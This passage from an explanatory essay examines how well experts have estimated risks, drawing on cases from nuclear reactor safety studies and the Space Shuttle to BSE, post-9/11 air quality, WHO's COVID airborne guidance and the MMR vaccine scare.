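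Macchi and Zulato did not test practising physicians, who may be more used to cumulative figures. A simpler experiment suggests that wording can sway doctors even when they have no figures to add up. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a survey of doctors and recently hospitalized patients in Geneva. Some read about an imaginary trial in which 96% of patients survived on a new drug and 94% on an old one, while others read the same result as death rates. The wording biased doctors' and patients' judgments of the drug to a similar degree, and people judged it most accurately when they saw survival, deaths and the relative reduction in deaths together.

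Statistical training may also help. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, a study from Argentina, found that lessons in probability and statistics partly reduced several framing effects among students and junior doctors. Medical experience alone seems to protect against these effects less than a clear presentation of the numbers does.

### Choosing experts or combining them

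A client who needs a risk estimate usually looks for the most experienced or respected expert. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested whether this works in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people with varying knowledge of Australia's Great Barrier Reef to predict measurements that agencies would soon take, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef or the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C.

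The researchers used structured elicitation, a set procedure for collecting judgments from several people. Each participant privately gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Small groups then compared and discussed their answers, and each member privately revised their own. The researchers averaged the revised answers, so nobody had to reach a consensus.

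Years of experience, self-rated expertise, a doctorate or professorship, and having given expert advice on the reef before did not predict accuracy. Colleagues had not recommended the most accurate participants. Women were slightly more accurate than men and much better calibrated. They gave wider ranges, which contained the truth 81% of the time, against a target of 80%. Men's ranges contained it 61% of the time.

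Most of the participants had advised on the reef before, so the study mainly compared people who already knew a lot about it, and its results do not show that such knowledge is useless. They do show that the usual ways of picking the best expert from such a group are unreliable. In *Risk and expert judgment*, Burgman, one of the researchers on the reef study, reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them. Asking colleagues who the best expert is may therefore reveal little more than who is most confident. Fame is no better a guide, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the more often experts on world politics spoke to the media and advised governments, the more overconfident they tended to be.

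Combining estimates worked better. Even before any discussion, the average estimates of most of the eight randomly formed groups were at least as accurate as the typical individual's. After the discussion, 44 people changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. An earlier study by Rowe and Wright may explain why revision helps. In groups that exchanged opinions in several rounds, the more accurate experts changed their minds less than the others, so the average moved towards the truth.

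Structured elicitation can cancel individual errors by averaging estimates, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares unless someone in the discussion notices it. If the true value is 20 and two people estimate 10 and 30, their average is exactly right, but if they estimate 10 and 14, their average of 12 is far too low. The British COVID experts had this problem with deaths, since more than half of them predicted less than half the true number. The reef predictions were about measurements that arrived within months, so they are only indirect evidence that structured elicitation would improve estimates of rare disasters.

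Practice in forecasting may matter as much as knowledge of the subject. Recchia and colleagues report that a group of amateurs on Metaculus, a forecasting website, appears to have outperformed infectious disease modellers on several COVID questions. But the experts came closer on the number of American COVID deaths in 2020. In May of that year, their median forecast was 256,000 and the amateurs' was 197,000, while the true figure was about 380,000.

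### A checklist for weighing an expert's estimate

An expert's estimate deserves more weight than a layperson's to the extent that the following are true. Even if none are, the layperson's estimate is not necessarily better, because laypeople usually lack these advantages too.

- The expert has judged many similar cases and soon learned how they turned out.
- The question is about something the expert actually works on, and asks for the answer in a form the expert normally uses.
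- Someone has checked the expert's past estimates against the outcomes. Seniority, confidence and fame are poor substitutes.
- The expert gives a range as well as a best estimate, and can explain what might put the outcome outside it.
- The expert gives the same answer when someone describes the risk in different but equivalent words.
- Other experts with different training and employers reached similar estimates before they saw this one.
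- The expert does not manage the hazard or profit from it.

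## How far have engineers underestimated accident risk?

Engineers who build reactors or spacecraft often have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. They calculate it from things they can count, such as how often a pump fails to start. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, produces explicit numbers that people can later compare with actual accidents.

### A small fault tree

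Analysts often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must all occur and add the probabilities when any one failure is enough, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity once in ten years. Its cooling pumps then depend on two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If neither starts, the core, which holds the fuel, overheats and melts. Each row of the table adds to this analysis.

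| What the analyst includes | Calculation | Core melts per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two generators that fail independently | 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 |
| A shared cause, such as a flood, that disables both generators in 1 of every 1,000 power cuts | add 1/10 × 1/1,000 | 11 |
| A fire, once in 20,000 years, that cuts off outside power and destroys both generators' cables | add 1/20,000 | 16 |

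An analyst who stops at the top row gets an answer 16 times too low, even with correct arithmetic and perfect data on generators. Hansson points out that no method can identify every chain of events that leads to a major accident in a complex system, so he thinks fault trees are good for finding weaknesses but can't establish the total risk.

Omissions can also make a risk estimate too high. If operators could bring in a portable generator in time on half the occasions when both diesel generators failed, an analyst who ignored this would double the estimated risk. We can tell which kind of omission matters more only by comparing estimates with the accident record.

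### The Reactor Safety Study

Early estimates of reactor accident risk were close to guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 US government study in which the experts polled put the chance of a major accident at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

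The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, tried to replace such guesses with calculation. Sixty people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. They concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melting each year, or about 18% over 40 years.

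So the study did not treat a core melt as practically impossible. It was reassuring mainly because of its estimates of the consequences. The most likely core melt would kill nobody, and with 100 reactors, accidents that killed 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years. The summary gave the same chance for a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American city. It also said the analysts were unlikely to have overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

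#### The Lewis review

In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, asked seven experts to review the study. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty of its results. They blamed thin data, weak treatment of failures with a shared cause, and some bad statistics. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low.

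A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates several of their points. It disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, and the study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The operators needed relief valves to keep the pressure low, but seven of the eleven valves failed early and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The study team later treated the failure of those four as a random event that could come at any moment, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and failed when the air ran out. Lewis and colleagues compare this to seeing a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

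The same fire showed how a study could overestimate the danger. The plant's staff used a pump meant for another purpose to keep the core covered with water, and they repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues thought the study made too little allowance for this kind of improvisation by operators.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the agency's response. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method more where the data were good enough.

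Both sides in the nuclear debate took this as support. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion that month, the physicist Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nobody could now rule out that reactors were unsafe. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, replied that nuclear accidents at power plants had killed nobody in over twenty years. Kendall had the better argument, because the record was too short to support Taylor's confidence. *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979) put American experience at about 440 reactor-years. Even if the true rate had been one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, twenty times the study's estimate, the chance of having none in that time would have been 64%.

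#### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, about two months after the NRC's statement, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in the first 440 reactor-years was about 2%. This suggests the estimate was too low, but a single accident can't show by how much.

The study was more useful for ranking dangers than for estimating the total risk. *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* (2011), by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, points out that the study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator error as significant causes of core melts. Both contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the regulator's priorities did not adequately reflect these findings. Official inquiries into the accident then called for more risk assessment,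 and the method gradually returned to favour.

### The record by 2011

The study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about 0.7 melts by 2011. The world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by then, according to the Max Planck Society's *Probability of contamination from severe nuclear reactor accidents is higher than expected*. Five reactors actually melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

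| How to count | Number | Compared with the 0.7 expected | Chance of at least this many at the study's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor that melted | 5 | 7 times | 0.1% |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4 times | 4% |
| Fukushima as one accident, without Chernobyl | 2 | 3 times | 16% |

The top row overstates the evidence against the study, because the calculation treats the melts as independent, but a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable, because the study covered only the water-cooled designs then used in the United States, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Fukushima is harder to exclude on those grounds, since it had boiling-water reactors of an American type, although the study had not assessed Japanese sites. The 16% in the bottom row is too favorable to the study, because anyone who leaves out Chernobyl should also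 leave out the years that other reactors of its type ran safely.

The study therefore probably underestimated the chance of a core melt, perhaps by a factor of three to seven, though two or three separate accidents are too few to settle the figure. Soon after Three Mile Island, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) defended the study, arguing that its core-melt estimate could not be too low by more than a factor of four. That limit has held up fairly well if Fukushima counts as one accident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, took the view that the study's numbers were most likely quite pessimistic, which has not held up.

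Some critics claim a far larger error. The Max Planck Society, reporting on *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012), puts the risk of a major accident at 200 times a 1990 NRC estimate. That estimate was for a core melt that also escapes containment, the sealed building around the reactor. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, 2011) gives the NRC's 1990 estimate for core melts alone as 1 in 10,000 per year. That rate implies about 1.5 melts by 2011, so it was too low by a factor of two or three. The factor of 200 also comes from counting Fukushima as three accidents and treating all reactor designs alike.

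Still, engineers seem to have estimated large releases of radioactivity less accurately than core melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a cautious industry figure of 1 large release per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.1 large releases in the history of nuclear power. Two accidents have caused large releases, or one if Chernobyl is excluded. A shared cause could explain this too, since a flood that cuts off power to the cooling pumps can also disable the equipment that protects the containment.

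An error of this size doesn't necessarily change the case for nuclear power. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who campaigned for nuclear power, uses the study's figures in his chapter *Nuclear Power* to calculate that core melts would cause 0.02 deaths per reactor per year, compared with about 25 from the air pollution of a coal-burning plant. If melts were seven times as common, the reactor's figure would rise to only 0.14. The error also doesn't mean that laypeople who expected a reactor accident to kill hundreds of thousands were right.

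The study also warned against multiplying its rate by the number of reactors expected in 2000, since later reactors would probably be safer. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, supports that expectation. The rate of costly accidents per reactor has fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. But Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage, so a tally made in 2010 would have missed more than half of it.

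### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

Three years before the Fukushima Daiichi disaster, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had an estimate of a tsunami large enough to cause it. The plant's designers in the 1960s had prepared for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one from Chile that reached the region in 1960. By 2009 TEPCO had raised the figure to 6.1 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around four of the plant's six reactors, including the three that later melted, was 10 metres above the sea.

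In 2002, a Japanese government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. When TEPCO's engineers applied this forecast to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2008, they calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. Another calculation, based on a tsunami in 869, gave about 9 metres. TEPCO's managers doubted the 15.7-metre figure and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site and disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

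This was the kind of shared cause that a simple fault tree misses. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had listed floods and tsunamis among the causes that engineers should defend against directly, because nobody could show that the calculations covered every such cause.

The Japanese parliament's independent commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency stressed in its 2015 report that people in Japan widely assumed nuclear plants were too safe for such an accident to happen. TEPCO acknowledged in 2012 that it had feared new safety measures would make local people think the existing plant was unsafe. This case fits Sjöberg's finding that people who manage a risk tend to play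 it down.

The managers had some reason to doubt the 2002 forecast. Earthquake experts disagreed about it, and the estimate that proved right is easier to pick out in hindsight. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, partly because it did not consider the forecast reliable enough. But the managers didn't have to believe the forecast to act on it. If they had given it only a 10% chance of being right, and assumed that, if it was right, a wave of that size would reach the plant once in 500 years, they would have added a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster per year to their estimate of the risk. That is four times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate for core melts from all causes. Waterproof doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost little compared with such a disaster.

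### The Space Shuttle

The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

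If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is 0.025%. A loss like Challenger's within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. One accident is usually weak evidence about a probability, but these two estimates were so far apart that it was enough to choose between them.

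NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 missions. Two losses in 135 missions is a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses was 39% at the rate the engineers had estimated, compared with about one in a million at the managers' estimated rate.

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts estimated that the risk of losing a shuttle was roughly 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. By these estimates, even the engineers had been too optimistic in 1986, and NASA had only about an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss.

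#### Where the low figures came from

NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might reduce the rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Over the whole programme, one booster out of 270 failed, which is within the range Feynman thought great care might achieve.

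Managers also treated each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. In a test, a ring failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Engineers would call that a design failure because the beam should not crack at all, and the rings were not supposed to erode. Near misses are more common than disasters and so give experts more feedback, but NASA's managers misread them.

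NASA managers made a similar mistake before the Columbia disaster. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and struck shuttles on many flights, and managers had come to regard this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. Feynman, the programme's best-known critic, had examined the boosters, main engines and electronics, but not the tank.

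The estimates for the shuttle's three main engines show how much depended on whom NASA asked.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre that managed them | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

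Managers and the manufacturer had the most to lose from a high estimate of risk, and they gave the lowest estimates. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, so ignorance can't explain the company's low figure. Feynman suggests that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or may have believed their own figures because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

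However, the main engines never destroyed a shuttle. If the independent engineer had been right, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss would have been between 7% and 26%. The highest estimate may therefore have overstated the risk, although NASA also improved the engines after 1986. The flight record can't show whether the risk was 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000, since 135 flights without such a loss would be likely at either rate.

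### Seven engineers and an embankment

Engineers can be overconfident even when they have no funding or reputation to protect. In the 1970s, M. E. Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in how soil and rock bear loads, to predict how high an embankment on soft clay could rise before the clay gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. The height at which the embankment failed was outside all seven ranges.

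If the engineers had been well calibrated, three or four of the seven ranges should have contained the true value. The chance of seven well-calibrated ranges all missing would have been 1 in 128 if the errors were independent. The result is striking, but it comes from a single test in which everyone judged the same embankment, so one oddity in the clay could have misled them all.

Overconfidence in the sense of giving too narrow a range differs from the shuttle managers' optimism because it doesn't inherently lead engineers to underestimate risk. An engineer whose range is too narrow may expect the clay to fail too early or too late, and one who expects it to fail too early will build too cautiously.

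For rare disasters, though, admitting more uncertainty usually raises the estimated risk, as in Hansson's example of the micro-organism. This holds even when the error could go either way. Suppose an engineer's estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 2,000, five times the original estimate. So Lewis and colleagues' complaint that the *Reactor Safety Study* understated its uncertainty mattered even though they couldn't say whether its risk estimates were too high or too low.

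Manufacturers now quote very low accident probabilities for their reactors. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for Areva's EPR reactor and about one in two million for Westinghouse's AP1000. The physicist M.V. Ramana calls such figures misleading. Experience won't test them soon. Even if the true rate were 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, there would be a 90% chance of no accident in the first 10,000. The estimates may be useful for comparing designs, but they are of little use for judging the risk of accidents that the analysts didn't think of.

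### Estimates that held up, and fears that did not

Engineers have also overestimated dangers. In 1970 and 1971, crude small-scale experiments suggested that a reactor's emergency cooling might fail because steam from the hot fuel would push the incoming water away. Alarmed scientists founded the Union of Concerned Scientists partly over this issue, and the government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research. According to Cohen, tests in 1979 showed that the system would work better than expected. Cohen is a partisan source, but the episode shows that engineers can resolve a concern when they can test it directly instead of multiplying probabilities.

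NASA's confidence in the shuttle's computers was justified. Feynman found that an independent group tested all the software the way a suspicious customer would, and that the programmers treated any error the group found as very serious. He judged the system to be of the highest quality, and no software fault ever destroyed a shuttle. NASA could therefore judge one part of the shuttle well even though it judged another badly.

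Successes like these get little attention because nobody holds an inquiry into a machine that works. Suppose engineers build 1,000 bridges and correctly estimate that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing. There is a 63% chance that at least one will collapse. If one does, the inquiry will find that its engineers had called it very safe, and they will look overconfident even though their estimate was correct. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about the card game bridge. A player dealt all thirteen spades gets into the newspaper, though any other specific hand is just as unlikely.

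The calculations above count all reactor-years and shuttle flights, including the safe ones, which removes part of this distortion. Some remains, since reactors and the shuttle are studied this way largely because of their disasters. An average error based on these two technologies would therefore probably be too large for engineering as a whole. The shuttle managers' error is harder to attribute to selection, because their own engineers estimated a much higher risk for the same machine before anyone knew how the programme would end.

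## How often has official reassurance proved wrong, and how often has alarm?

Engineers who assess reactors and spacecraft give probabilities that other people can later check. The public rarely hears these figures and instead hears a minister or an agency call something safe. Such a statement can be wrong because scientists misjudged the danger or because officials left out the scientists' doubts, and only the first is an error of expert judgment.

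### BSE

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986, and it spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. The government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, whether it threatened people. In February 1989 they reported that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

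The group reasoned by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had suffered from for more than 200 years. Nobody had found that scrapie harmed people who ate the sheep, so if BSE was scrapie in a new host, it was probably harmless to people too. But nobody knew whether it was scrapie, and no experiment could quickly settle the question, because these diseases take years to appear. None of the group's four members specialised in such diseases. They also expected 17,000 to 20,000 cattle to fall ill in total, but Britain eventually confirmed more than 180,000 cases.

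Ministers repeated the reassuring half of the group's conclusion. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. The chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat beef safely. The government had banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food the year before, but slaughterhouses did not always remove them properly. In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease, variant CJD, in ten young people. It has since killed almost 180 people in Britain.

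A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000. According to The Independent, Phillips said that constant government reassurance had misled the public. But the inquiry found that officials believed what they were saying, and felt "in their heart of hearts" that the worst would never happen. It also found that risk assessments had repeatedly been watered down to avoid alarming people, and recommended that advisers never do this.

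The fault therefore lay in both the estimate and the reporting. Southwood's group was wrong about people and badly wrong about cattle, but it did warn that its estimate might be wrong. Strict slaughterhouse rules could be justified even if ministers thought the danger unlikely, just as TEPCO's managers did not have to think a tsunami likely to justify acting on the forecast.

People who gave up beef in 1990 out of unease happened to be justified, but few of them knew anything about BSE that Southwood's group didn't. Later fears proved excessive. In 2000 epidemiologists still thought as many as 136,000 deaths were possible.

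### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In early May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. A few days later the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the radioactive cloud posed no risk to health in the United Kingdom. On 20 June the government stopped farmers in the area from moving or slaughtering sheep, because some lambs contained too much caesium. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012.

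Scientists, not politicians, were responsible for the mistaken three-week forecast, because they applied a rule for lowland clay to the acid peat of the Cumbrian hills. Clay binds caesium, so the grass soon stops taking it up and the sheep excrete what they have already eaten. Peat binds caesium poorly, so the grass can keep taking it up. A lamb that has twice the permitted level and loses half its caesium every three weeks will be fit for sale after three weeks on clean grass. If the grass replaces the caesium as fast as the lamb loses it, the lamb will never be fit for sale.

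Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers. Schmid (2016), in an essay on nuclear risk, calls the case a classic example of lay expertise. The farmers knew how sheep graze and remembered earlier incidents at Sellafield, a nearby nuclear reprocessing plant. Schmid credits the farmers with "more relevant and accurate predictions" than scientists who considered only the soil.

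In one of Wynne's examples, officials advised the farmers to keep their lambs longer in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner. The farmers knew that the valleys had too little grass for this and that overgrazing would hurt them in later years. In another, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral would lock up the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

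The farmers couldn't learn from keeping sheep how long caesium stays available in peat, so Schmid's praise fits their judgment of the official advice better than any forecast of contamination. Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, and they were partly right. Scientists replied, again too confidently, that the ratio between two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl, but later measurements indicated that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site.

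Baker's claim about health proved more accurate than the forecast. The restrictions kept the most contaminated lamb out of the shops, and the farmers' losses were mainly financial.

### The air after the World Trade Center collapse

On 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Christine Todd Whitman, said that she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003) that the agency did not have the data to support this statement. Air test results for dioxin and PCBs, two kinds of toxic chemical, arrived ten days after Whitman spoke, and results for fine particles arrived on 4 October.

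The EPA did have results for asbestos, but they were less reassuring than Whitman's statement. Dust had clogged the filters of 24 of the 69 air samples taken by 17 September, so nobody could analyse them. More than a quarter of the dust samples contained over 1% asbestos. The 1% threshold was the smallest amount that one method of microscopy could measure, not a safety limit.

EPA officials later told the watchdog that "safe" had referred only to the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults who did not work at the site. The press releases generally left out these conditions, though they did warn rescue and cleanup workers.

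| Press release | Draft | Version the EPA issued |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September, headline | The EPA is testing the sites for hazards | The EPA "Reassures Public About Environmental Hazards" |
| 13 September, asbestos | Even low levels are hazardous in this situation | Brief, low-level exposure is unlikely to cause significant health effects |
| 16 September, dust samples | Samples from one street show higher levels of asbestos | Samples of 2.1% to 3.3% are "slightly above the 1 percent trigger" |
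| 16 September, office workers | The samples raise concern for people returning to offices near that street | It is "safe for New Yorkers to go back to work" in the financial district |

A White House official asked for the changes of 16 September, and the EPA made them all. The watchdog could not find out who had changed the earlier release. Whitman's chief of staff said that national security and the desire to reopen Wall Street had also influenced the releases. The failure was mainly in reporting, because at least some of the EPA's experts understood the problem. One EPA specialist wrote in an email on 19 September that 1% asbestos was not a safe level.

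How wrong the reassurance was depends on who was exposed and where. A draft assessment by EPA scientists concluded that, after the first few days, the outdoor air was unlikely to harm the general public. Outside experts whom the watchdog interviewed broadly agreed about asbestos beyond the site. Rescue workers fared much worse. In early results from one study, 78% of those sampled had suffered lung ailments. The head of the EPA's press office said that the White House official had removed advice to have homes professionally cleaned, and nobody knows how much dust residents breathed indoors while cleaning up themselves.

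More than 5,000 people have since died of 9/11-related illness, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Commissioner Nadia I. Shihata Updates the Public* (2026). Pazmino and Koretski, in *NYC Mayor Mamdani releases 9/11 records showing officials misled New Yorkers*, report 49,000 certified cancers in a federal health programme with at least 140,000 members. These totals do not measure the harm from Whitman's statement, because they include firefighters, whom the EPA had told to take precautions, and probably some people who would have developed cancer anyway.

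In September 2026, New York City released about 170,000 pages of records. The NYC Mayor's Office's *25 Years Later, Mamdani Administration Opens City’s 9/11 Records to the Public* (2026) includes a statement from Congressman Jerry Nadler that City Hall had predicted devastating illness among thousands of people. The best-known document, a memo to a deputy mayor, supports a narrower claim. According to Pazmino and Koretski, it cited an estimate of 35,000 potential plaintiffs, about 10,000 of whom would file claims, but also said that the city seemed to have a strong defence. The memo forecast lawsuits, which people can bring whether or not the air made them ill. Other records are more damaging because they include officials' warnings about test results in October and November 2001. The city's investigation into what officials knew was still preliminary in September 2026.

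Whitman admitted in 2016 that she had been wrong, according to Lotz (2026), *NYC unveils records suggesting officials knew air was unsafe after 9/11*. But in 2026 she said that the comments had rested entirely on EPA scientists' analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the missing results. However, the EPA's watchdog found that the agency had not tried to hide its monitoring data.

The watchdog also cites a telephone poll showing that the public did not believe the air was safe. New Yorkers had good reason to be uneasy because they could see and smell the dust, but they could not tell asbestos from concrete by sight.

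### Was COVID-19 airborne?

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. WHO's *FACT CHECK* (2020) said the virus spread mainly in droplets "too heavy to hang in the air" and advised people to stay at least a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands.

*Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief WHO issued the same weekend, was more careful than the public notice. It said that current evidence pointed primarily to droplets and contact, and that some hospital procedures might put the virus into the air. Nobody yet knew how often people caught it by breathing shared air in ordinary rooms, but the public notice treated the question as settled.

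The brief also got the physics wrong. It treated respiratory droplets wider than about 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as too heavy to float. In still air, a droplet 100 micrometres wide falls 1.5 metres in about 5 seconds, but one of 10 micrometres takes about 8 minutes and one of 5 micrometres about 33 minutes. Many of the droplets that WHO considered too heavy could therefore drift across a room before landing.

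The people who pointed this out were also experts, many of them physicists and engineers who study airborne particles. Within days, 36 scientists had formed a group to argue for airborne spread. Lustig Vijay (2020), in *WHO Concedes Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, reports that almost 240 scientists publicly criticised WHO that July, and that three days later WHO accepted that it could not rule out short-range airborne spread. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's statements, dates the first such acknowledgement to 9 July, though WHO still mainly emphasised droplets and surfaces.

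One group of experts made this error and another group could correct it, much as biologists and physicists saw different dangers in nuclear waste. Laypeople who opened their windows in March 2020 did the right thing, but most did so only out of caution. Nobody can say how many infections an earlier warning would have prevented, because people might not have followed it.

### Alarms that the evidence did not support

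#### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the London doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism, in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. For eight of them, parents or a doctor linked the first signs to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The paper did not claim to prove a connection, but Wakefield told a press conference that children should have separate vaccines. Health officials said MMR was safe. Over the following years, the share of young children in England who received MMR fell from about 92% to about 80%.

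Coincidence could easily have produced the pattern. Children get the vaccine early in their second year, when parents often first notice signs of autism. Suppose 600,000 children a year receive it, and the parents of 3,000 of them first notice signs at a random point in the following 12 months. About 115 of those families would notice the signs within two weeks of the injection, even if the vaccine did nothing.

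Researchers had to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones to rule out coincidence. A 2002 Danish study of 537,303 children did this and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their interpretation of the results in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, after the General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

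Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, review this case and also find that the large studies showed no link. They wrongly name thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative, as the suspected cause. MMR never contained it, and the worry about it concerned other vaccines. They are right that low MMR uptake among young children did not cause the mumps outbreak of the early 2000s, which mostly affected young adults who had missed the programme. But a measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 produced more than 1,200 reported cases, many among children who had missed the vaccine during the scare, and one death.

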